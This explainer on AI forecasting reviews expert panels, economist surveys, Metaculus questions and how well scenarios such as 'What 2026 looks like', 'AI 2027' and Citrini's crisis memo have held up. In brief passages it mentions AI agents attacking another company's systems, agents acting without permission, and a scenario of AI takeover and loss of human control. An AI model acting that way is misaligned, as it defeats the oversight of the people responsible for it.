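The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The panel's computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers answer questions every month for three years. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

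Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and Aigazine summarise some of the experts' early forecasts:

| Measure | At the time | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US working hours in which people use AI | 4.1% | 18% | |
| US adults who use AI for companionship | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% | 12% |

On these figures, more than four fifths of working hours in 2030 would still involve no AI. The companionship forecast is more striking, because if nearly a third of adults turned to AI for company, it would have some of the cultural influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, even though economic output might hardly change.

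*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel also considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes every human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies in between. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

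A reader pointed out that those numbers were not quite probabilities, because the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An answer of 23% for "rapid" could come from someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will pick it, or from someone who is sure that 23% will pick it and 49% will pick "moderate", and who therefore thinks "rapid" has no chance of being the most popular choice.

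In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effects by 2040 would compare with those of earlier technologies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts gave an average probability of 35% to a change on the scale of electricity, 24% to one on the scale of agriculture, and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. Only the last two would clearly meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Together they total 35%, so the experts thought transformative AI by 2040 about as likely as a change on the scale of electricity.

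The experts expected AGI later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

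The institute defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not teachers would not meet this definition. It might still meet Karnofsky's threshold of half of all wages, so the intermediate period could end long before the panel agreed that AGI existed.

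### Economists on growth and employment

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Participants first gave forecasts across all possibilities, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. This separates beliefs about AI's future capabilities from beliefs about its economic effects.

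The rapid scenario in this survey is extreme. AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists gave it an average of 14%. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045–2049:

| Group | All possibilities considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
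| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Even in the economists' rapid scenario, output grows 3.5% a year and takes 20 years to double, far longer than the four years in Christiano's test. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than in their general forecast. In the insurance-office formula, automating just 20% of work at no cost produces a gain of that size. The economists must therefore expect firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for decades, or something else to hold growth back. They mentioned slow adoption, shortages of chips and power, ageing populations and war.

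Employment would change more. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of American adults who have a job or want one to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the long-run fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Two people who both saw the rapid scenario come true in 2030 could still disagree widely about the following decades, so better benchmark scores would do little to settle the argument.

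Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the economists "leading" in its summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but only two of the 69 came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in interest in AI.

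### Two dates on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. Two of its most popular questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will appear. The time between the median dates can look like a forecast of the intermediate period:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
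|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Neither question is about society. In the original wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a weakly general system has to pass four tests:

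- It passes a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which it has to seem human in conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to.
- It does as well as the top quarter of students on a school mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
- It learns to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

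The requirements for general AI, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, are harder to meet. The system must pass as human for two hours while judges try to expose it using text, images and sound. It must also answer expert questions in many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari.

AI could take over most office work and the second question would still be open if no robot could build the car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says the definition is also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or do most remote jobs.

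Even with better definitions, the difference between two medians is not a forecast of the time between two events. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
| B | 2027 | 2040 | 13 |
| C | 2029 | 2030 | 1 |

The median dates, 2027 and 2030, are three years apart, but the gap between the events is one year in two of the futures and thirteen in the third. To forecast the gap, people have to consider both events together.

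The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. The median was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months a year later, with a middle range of 8 months to nearly 10 years. If weakly general AI arrived in September 2027, a gap of 28 months would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. These dates need not contradict each other, because different people answer the two questions and a superintelligence may not need to build model cars, as the general AI question requires, but they show that a timeline built from separate medians is unreliable.

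Metaculus also has a question about transformative AI. In October 2025 its median was May 2042, almost 15 years after the median for weakly general AI at the time. This gap is still a difference between medians, and only 163 people had answered the question about transformative AI. But transformative AI is closer to the end of the intermediate period than a robotics test is, and the gap is several times as long as the gap to that test.

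### Forecasts of world output

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) is a forecasting question based on Christiano's test. In April 2025, its 221 forecasters gave a 57% chance that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. This is within the 50–60% range implied by Christiano's revised estimate. Forty-five forecasters gave a 61% chance to his other prediction, that output would double over eight years before it first doubled in two.

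*Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asks whether this will happen before 2050. The probability was 43% in October 2025. This is lower than the 57% on the first question, even though a yes to either question requires output to double in four years. The difference is probably because people answering the first question mostly considered futures in which growth does speed up, and compared the ways it might do so.

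The platform's forecasters expected growth to follow AGI fairly soon, with a median of 3.4 years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous peak. The middle range started about a year and a half before AGI, so some forecasters thought weaker AI might produce the jump. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), they also gave a 58% chance that output would grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI, though few of the economists in Karger's survey would agree.

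### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters gave AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. They used Metaculus's definition of general AI, and Metaculus forecasters now put the chance by 2030 at nearly 50%. In 2025 the institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups had expected too little progress in AI.

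AI Impacts found the same tendency among researchers who publish on AI. In 2022, these researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later they said 2025, though AI could arguably do so already. Over the same year, their median date for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

The same researchers gave much later dates for the automation of all occupations, with a 20% chance by 2079. As 80,000 Hours points out, the gap is puzzling, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The respondents may have pictured a long period in which machines could do everything but people still worked in some jobs, such as the priesthood. Or they may have answered carelessly. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

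Surveys can be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code.

LEAP's monthly questions reduce this delay, but the forecasts can still fall behind. In April 2026 the institute asked experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

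These underestimates concern AI's abilities, so they don't show that forecasts of social change are also too low. A forecaster could underestimate AI's progress on every benchmark and still be right that offices will change slowly. A good record on questions that resolve in months also may not carry over to the economists' growth forecasts or LEAP's figures for companionship, which have target dates years away.

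Forecasts of distant dates can also change a lot. Metaculus' median forecast for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Between July and October 2026 it moved by almost two years. A plan that depends on one of these dates may need rewriting within months.

### Few questions about institutions

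About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI on Metaculus. Questions about wider society attract far fewer forecasters. In June 2026, 11 people had forecast whether employment in finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in a single month before 2030, and they gave it a 6% chance. Three had considered whether governments would nationalise particular AI companies.

Many of the questions about society also cover only the years after AGI. In one, forecasters estimate what share of Americans will have jobs five years after AGI. Their median forecast is 39.7%, compared with an actual share of about 60% in recent years. Only 28 people answered, and the middle range of their forecasts runs from 18% to 56%.

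Economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey mostly supported a large retraining programme for workers who lose jobs to AI, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median LEAP expert saw a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Barnett and Yudkowsky could both accept that number, since they disagree about how governments would respond to such an event.

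Forecasting questions about institutions are hard to write because an institution can change without any public event. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. That question would resolve yes even if nobody enforced the law. Similarly, a forecast of whether a country will hold its next election can't measure the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which voting continues but matters less. A better question might be what share of a government's revenue will come from taxes on AI companies in 2035, provided that someone collects the figure.

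## Year-by-year scenarios and their record

A scenario is a dated account in which events follow from one another, so its writer has to decide how people would respond to each change. A forecasting question, by contrast, covers one event, such as whether a country passes a law. Some of the dates in several well-known scenarios have now passed.

### Writing one year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact while he wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. A writer using this method first decides what AI can do in a given year, then asks how companies, governments and the public would react, and starts the next year from the result.

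In his account of propaganda, developments in one year lead to those in later years. By 2024, language models have made persuasive text cheap to produce, so campaigns and governments train them to shift opinion, while online platforms use similar models to censor users and nudge their views. Small groups that want their own platforms can't afford the best models. By 2026 the internet has therefore settled into a few large territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. The same environment has shaped American politicians, and their government can barely act.

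Kokotajlo wanted to work forwards in time without knowing how the story would end, whereas most authors choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it.

Each detail added to a scenario gives it another chance to be wrong. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It falls to about 12% with twenty such steps, and to about 11% with ten steps at 80% each.

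Even the most likely story can therefore be very unlikely. If each year can go in three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the most likely path through five years has about a 3% chance, and each of the other 242 paths is less likely still. Kokotajlo similarly expected events to diverge quickly from his story, but knew of no equally detailed account that was clearly more plausible.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors, describes the same trade-off. A vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to examine.

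Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Kokotajlo why he writes stories instead of only giving probabilities for single events. Kokotajlo recommends doing both. Someone who writes out a possibility they had dismissed may find that every step makes sense, or that the plot has holes they can't fix. Stories can also clear up arguments about abstractions such as "fast takeoff", because each side can point to the events it has in mind.

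The method also raises questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo only thought about how chatbots would talk about their feelings when he reached the point in his story when hundreds of millions of people were using them. The method can also show people the limits of their views. Before Kokotajlo wrote his story, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said he couldn't write a plausible year-by-year account of world output for anything but a ridiculously fast takeoff.

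### Kurzweil's 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019. He didn't cover the years in between, but his predictions are specific enough to grade. Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI forecasts, organised two gradings.

The accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 depended heavily on who graded them. Kurzweil counted 102 of the 108 as correct, or 94%. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reports that the harshest group of outside assessors judged 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong's own grading was the most favourable of the outside ones, and he concluded that Kurzweil could not claim accuracy above 50%. He still thought 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were not answers to yes-or-no questions.

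Some of the disagreement came from how to grade predictions with several parts. Armstrong was willing to call a prediction weakly true if most of it held up. Another reader wanted every part to be right, so each added detail gave a prediction another way to fail. He gave Kurzweil 10–20%, but admitted that the score would rise if he graded each sentence separately.

Armstrong divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Thirty-four people responded, 24 of whom graded every statement, giving 3,078 judgements. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed assessors to ignore how trivial a prediction was but take its date seriously. A forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false, whereas one for "around 2018" could count as true. Assessors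 also had to ignore anything Covid had changed.

Armstrong wondered beforehand whether the longer period would let trends overcome short-term noise or simply give the predictions more ways to go wrong. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the answer:

| Judgement | Share of gradings for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
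| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Several of the failed predictions were about wearable or immersive technology. Kurzweil expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so realistic that a caller could seem to be in the room. Video calls had become routine by 2019, but they still showed flat images on a screen.

The gap between Kurzweil's 94% and the assessors' 30% is also a reason to be cautious about any scenario that only its own authors have graded.

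### "What 2026 looks like"

An outside reader graded Kokotajlo's story in February 2025. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 claims about 2022–2024:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of predictions graded fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the work and relied mostly on intuition, so individual verdicts could easily change. Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo by then, also commented on the scores before publication.

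The grader also rated how hard each claim was to make in 2021. Two of the most impressive were that AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year, and that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The grader had the impression that technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society.

Events since then give the same impression, with some exceptions:

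| Kokotajlo's story | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2025, companies improve AI by running it for longer instead of making it bigger | Largely right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 | Right, and too low: ChatGPT alone has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | Right, especially in programming |
| AI has not sped up world economic growth by 2026 | Right |
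| Excitement about AI fades in 2024 | Wrong |
| New factories relieve the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: the shortage grew worse |
| Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election | Wrong |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into territories by 2026 | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. In 2021 many technology companies openly leaned left and used their moderation rules to influence debate. He expected them to use AI to do this more effectively, and their opponents to build separate platforms in response. Instead, many companies stopped, some supported Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, where plenty of left-wing users stayed.

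Kokotajlo's main mistake was about what owners and managers would want to do with AI. He still thinks companies could use it to test and refine persuasive messages as he described. His later predictions, including the territories and the government that could barely act, relied largely on his mistaken view of what owners and managers would want.

He also thinks AI propaganda may be as powerful as he predicted without anyone having noticed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Secret influence is hard to rule out, but it wouldn't support the claim about territories, because anyone could see them if they existed.

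He did better on chatbots' personalities. In the story, users get bored with chatbots that deny having feelings, so companies move towards chatbots that give more interesting answers. By 2026, chatbots describe the pains and pleasures of their existence and call for justice between humans and AIs. Kokotajlo now calls this partly right. Companies began with flat denials and then moved away from them, but in different directions. Anthropic wrote a long constitution to shape its model's character, while OpenAI still presents its model more as a tool. Collier doubted that customers' preferences had driven these choices, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

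Scott Alexander, another of Kokotajlo's later co-authors, was more generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then retracted this in the next line and listed exceptions, including the story's forecasts about propaganda. The story's correct claims helped make it famous, and it is hard to know how many equally careful stories from 2021 would have failed, since few people published one. Kokotajlo had anticipated that critics would have the benefit of hindsight, and challenged them to produce something they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

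Many readers also missed that he expected AI to take over in 2027 and a singularity to follow between 2027 and 2029, as he explained in a later note. Readers who thought transformative AI was more than twenty years away told him the story seemed about right, apparently without noticing that the AI in it was close to being able to speed up its own development. In his 2026, politics has changed a good deal, but the economy still looks ordinary a year before people lose control. This matches his argument that the point of no return could come before growth picks up.

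### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo published a more ambitious scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, with Alexander, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Most of the action takes place in 2027, but the earlier chapters describe a society adjusting to weaker AI.

In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order food or add up a budget. Few people adopt them, because they often bungle simple tasks. Coding and research agents, which get less public attention, begin to transform their professions. In mid-2026, China's leaders commit to the AI race and bring the country's projects together.

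By late 2026 the public no longer expects the excitement about AI to fade, though people disagree about how important it will be. AI has taken some jobs and created others. It can do everything a computer science degree teaches, so junior programmers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The stock market has risen 30% in the year. Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington.

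AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction with a number, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, then averaged the results by category. Overall, reality moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, changes that take 13 months in the scenario would take 20 months in reality.

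The results behind the average varied widely. A score on a coding test was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the prediction that personal assistants would disappoint. They had predicted that the leading company would have a lead of three to nine months, but estimated the real lead at two months at most.

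In August 2026 AI Futures Project estimated a pace of 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also changed what it counted. It dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come out so low, so the new estimate doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier one.

Their biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they thought AI was plainly a bigger topic than a year earlier and suspected they had picked a poor measure. They also called the chapter on China more of a miss, since they had seen no sign of the government merging its AI projects. They had been about right on Chinese technology. In the story, Chinese models were six months behind the best American ones, and the actual gap was about seven months.

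Second Thoughts, a blog about AI's progress, objected that the 65% was based largely on benchmarks and data centres. The figure for how much AI was speeding up AI research, which matters most to the rest of the story, was only 17%. The authors replied that this figure was low mostly because they had since reduced their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time of publication.

Later evidence fits the scenario better on this point. In the story, AI makes progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, close to the figure of about 1.8 that METR's estimates imply for Anthropic.

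The evidence on jobs also broadly fits, at least for young programmers. The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and that AI may be one of the reasons. Yet in March, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave only a 48% chance that AI would be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches by the end of the year. The forecast that the leading company's revenue would reach $55 billion a year in 2026 was too low, as Anthropic's had passed $80 billion by the end of October.

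Using a single figure for pace assumes that reality is following the same path as the scenario. This makes sense for revenue, which can reach a given level early or late, but less sense for China's decision to merge its AI projects, which may come late or never. A scenario could therefore score 75% on its numerical predictions even if its political predictions were wrong.

Some critics published their own forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) called the scenario "way off" and predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. Another critic accepted most of the scenario's technical story but expected fiercer competition, worse security, more AI agents acting without permission and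 less of a political awakening. So far, that forecast has been closer to events than either the scenario or *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

### Citrini's economic crisis

The investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* names its authors as James van Geelen, who runs the firm, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

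The crash happens because AI works well. The Recruiting Life, a careers newsletter, sets out the main steps, which begin with real events and continue into the future:

1. In late 2025, coding agents let small teams copy expensive software in weeks, so software companies can no longer charge high prices.
2. Companies cut office staff to raise profits and spend the savings on more AI, which can then replace the next group of workers.
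3. From early 2027, AI agents make buying decisions for consumers. Businesses that profited from customers' lack of time or patience lose income.
4. Workers who have lost well-paid jobs spend less. Other businesses suffer and cut more staff.

The damage spreads to payment companies and mortgages. By June 2028 American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from a peak of about 8,000, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*. Unemployment also reached 10% in 2009, after the financial crisis, so the outcome is a severe recession with an unusual cause rather than a new kind of society.

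Most growth models leave this danger out. Korinek and Suh's model, for example, has a single household, which can spend its profits when its wages fall. In Citrini's scenario, workers lose wages while other people collect the profits, and those people spend a smaller share of their income than the workers do.

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for the spiral to run away. Suppose $100 billion moves from workers, who spend 95 cents of each dollar, to shareholders, who spend 55 cents. Spending falls by $40 billion. If every dollar of lost spending leads to layoffs that remove a further r dollars, the total loss is:

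40/(1−r) billion dollars

At r = 0.5 the loss is $80 billion, and at r = 0.9 it is $400 billion. The loss is unlimited only if r is 1 or more. Building data centres, cutting interest rates and paying unemployment benefits all lower r by restoring spending. Falling prices also help anyone who still has an income. Citrini's mechanism could therefore cause a recession under fairly ordinary assumptions, but an endless spiral would require companies, shareholders and governments to keep spending far too little to replace the spending workers have lost.

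The best-known reply came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the firm's argument that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomics. The firm pointed out that American unemployment was 4.28%, planned AI investment was about 2% of output, and job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. It also argued that the story depends on AI spreading very fast, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect.

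The figure for job postings is weaker evidence than it seems. Haldar, a software engineer and blogger, presented it alongside payroll data showing that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 16% relative to the least exposed. The economists who reported that gap, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, put it at 19% in an August 2026 update. Postings show how many people companies want to hire, while payrolls show who has a job. Both figures can be right if companies advertise for experienced engineers and stop taking trainees. Neither shows the broad loss of well-paid work that Citrini's spiral requires.

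Investors reacted within a day. The S&P 500 fell by more than 1% on the Monday after publication, and IBM had its largest one-day fall in 25 years. TechCentral.ie's *Dark AI worldview frightens US stock markets* (2026) links both falls to the scenario. New tariffs were also worrying investors, so the fall in the index is weak evidence of the scenario's effect. The falls of 4–6% in Uber, American Express, Mastercard and DoorDash, all of which Citrini had named, are stronger evidence. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first AI selloff partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

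Until then, investors had mostly worried that AI would disappoint. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes the new fear that it might do too much. Share prices had moved because of a scenario set in 2028, before anyone could check whether its events would happen.

### Letting other people choose the reactions

A writer working alone has to invent the decisions of presidents, executives and voters, and can make them all fit the plot. Role-playing exercises use the same year-by-year method but give those decisions to different people. In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to develop advanced AI, teams act for governments and AI companies. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and the people running the game work out what happens before the next turn.

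A scenario writer might expect two governments to sign a treaty after an AI accident. When players act out the scenario in a game, the team that is ahead might refuse to sign, or might sign and carry on in secret. If several groups of players do either, the writer has reason to doubt that part of the scenario.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *The AI 2027 Report* that wargames informed their scenario, and they ran about 25 of them. These didn't prevent the errors about public attention and China. Players usually come from the small group of people already interested in AI, so they may be quicker than real politicians to see it as the most important issue. They also spend an afternoon making decisions only about AI, while a real cabinet also has to deal with wars, budgets and elections. Games are probably better at showing how rivals might respond to each other than at showing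 whether they would be paying attention to AI.

Publishing several scenarios at once also avoids depending on one writer's guess. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which companies need so much customisation and staff training that AI changes work slowly, and private money for the largest AI training facilities runs out. Slow change at work fits most of the 2026 business surveys, but investors have kept funding the facilities. Having several scenarios makes it easier to see that events have followed one on adoption and another on investment.

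### Technology, business and politics

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 often failed because the technology didn't exist. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did much better on technology, looking only a few years ahead and extending trends that companies were already spending heavily to continue. They also did well on some social questions. Kokotajlo foresaw how popular chatbots would be and that economic growth wouldn't change, and the revenue forecast in "AI 2027" was, if anything, too low.

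The clearer division is between what people buy and what institutions decide. Sales are the sum of millions of small choices, so one unusual customer hardly affects the total. The political claims depended on a few people and organisations: Musk, Trump, the Chinese leadership and the managers who set moderation rules. If one of them acts differently, the outcome changes, and forecasters can rarely predict that from a trend line.

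Wrong political claims are also easier to excuse afterwards. Whether OpenAI earned $18 billion can be settled quickly, but people can still disagree about whether AI has damaged public debate or whether China has woken up to AI. Scenario writers could make their political claims easier to check by attaching numbers to them, such as how many members of a parliament mention AI in a month or how many government AI projects report to one ministry. "AI 2027" did this for public attention, so its authors could identify that forecast as their largest numerical error.

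## Vinge's stories of the last years before the singularity

Vinge had a practical reason to write about the years before the singularity, since he could not write convincingly about the years after it. The "opaque wall across the future" that he described in 1993 blocked the stories he most enjoyed. In a 2003 interview, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he liked both technically careful science fiction and tales of interstellar empires. But any such empire now seemed likely to belong to beings that neither he nor his readers could understand.

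Vinge knew several ways to write about the future without depicting life after the singularity. One was to invent a disaster that sets technology back to a level readers can follow. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature differ between regions of the galaxy, and superhuman minds cannot exist in the slower ones. Vinge told the Hungarian magazine SFmag in 2012 that he invented these "Zones" to tell stories without confronting the singularity directly. He set other stories before the singularity and showed people living through its approach.

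### "True Names" and *Marooned in Realtime*

In "True Names" (1981), hackers who call themselves warlocks meet in the Other Plane, a virtual world where they hide behind invented characters. Vinge meant the story to depict about 2013. He found it very easy to write because it mostly extended a single trend, progress in computer networks. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who observed in 1995 that many internet veterans credited the story with shaping their ideas about how to run the net. The story is therefore hard to judge as a forecast, because some of its readers helped build what it described.

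*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) depends on an invention called the bobble, a sphere inside which time stops. People can use it to travel into the future but never back. Those who come out after the 23rd century find the Earth empty, and a small group tries to gather enough of them to restart civilisation.

Travellers have only the equipment they owned when they left. Those from the 21st century are almost helpless beside those from the last years before everyone vanished, whose machines can build a town or fight a war by themselves. Even among these later travellers, leaving a few years after someone else is a real advantage. Vinge can show accelerating change without narrating two centuries of history, because people from different stages of it meet and have to bargain with one another.

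None of the survivors in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* saw what happened to everybody else. Some blame an alien attack, some think humanity destroyed itself, and others believe it passed through a singularity. The last to leave their own time can describe only the years just before the disappearance, when people worked more and more closely with their machines. Vinge recommended the book to new readers because it deals with many of the issues that interested him throughout his career.

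*Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* (2025) points out that the novel's characters remember a big-budget film of *The Lord of the Rings* from around the turn of the century. Vinge happened to be right about the timing, since the first of the real films came out in 2001, but he guessed that George Lucas would direct it. The actual director, Peter Jackson, had not yet released a feature film when the novel appeared.

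### Back to school in 2025

Vinge set his most detailed account of the approach to the singularity in San Diego in about 2025. He began with a novella, "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001), whose schoolchildren are so used to wearing computers that they have to take a special exam without them. He followed it with a short story about the same school, *Synthetic Serendipity* (Vinge, 2004), and the novel *Rainbows End* (2006), which started as a prequel to the novella.

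The main character of *Rainbows End* is Robert Gu, a famous poet and a cruel man, who recovers from years of Alzheimer's disease thanks to a new treatment. At 75 he looks like a man in his twenties. He regains his skill at hurting people but not his talent for poetry, and discovers a talent for engineering instead. To find a place in the new economy, he has to go to high school, where his classmates include teenagers and other rejuvenated old people, known as "retreads".

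Gu was ill while the world changed, but healthy people have fallen behind too. In *Synthetic Serendipity*, Xiaowen Xu has doctorates in physics and electrical engineering but can't understand a current technical paper. A chip she designed now appears in the museum section of a parts catalogue. Another pupil, Ralston Blount, was a senior university administrator. He refused to wear a computer because he thought it demeaning, "like an executive doing his own typing", and his career ended.

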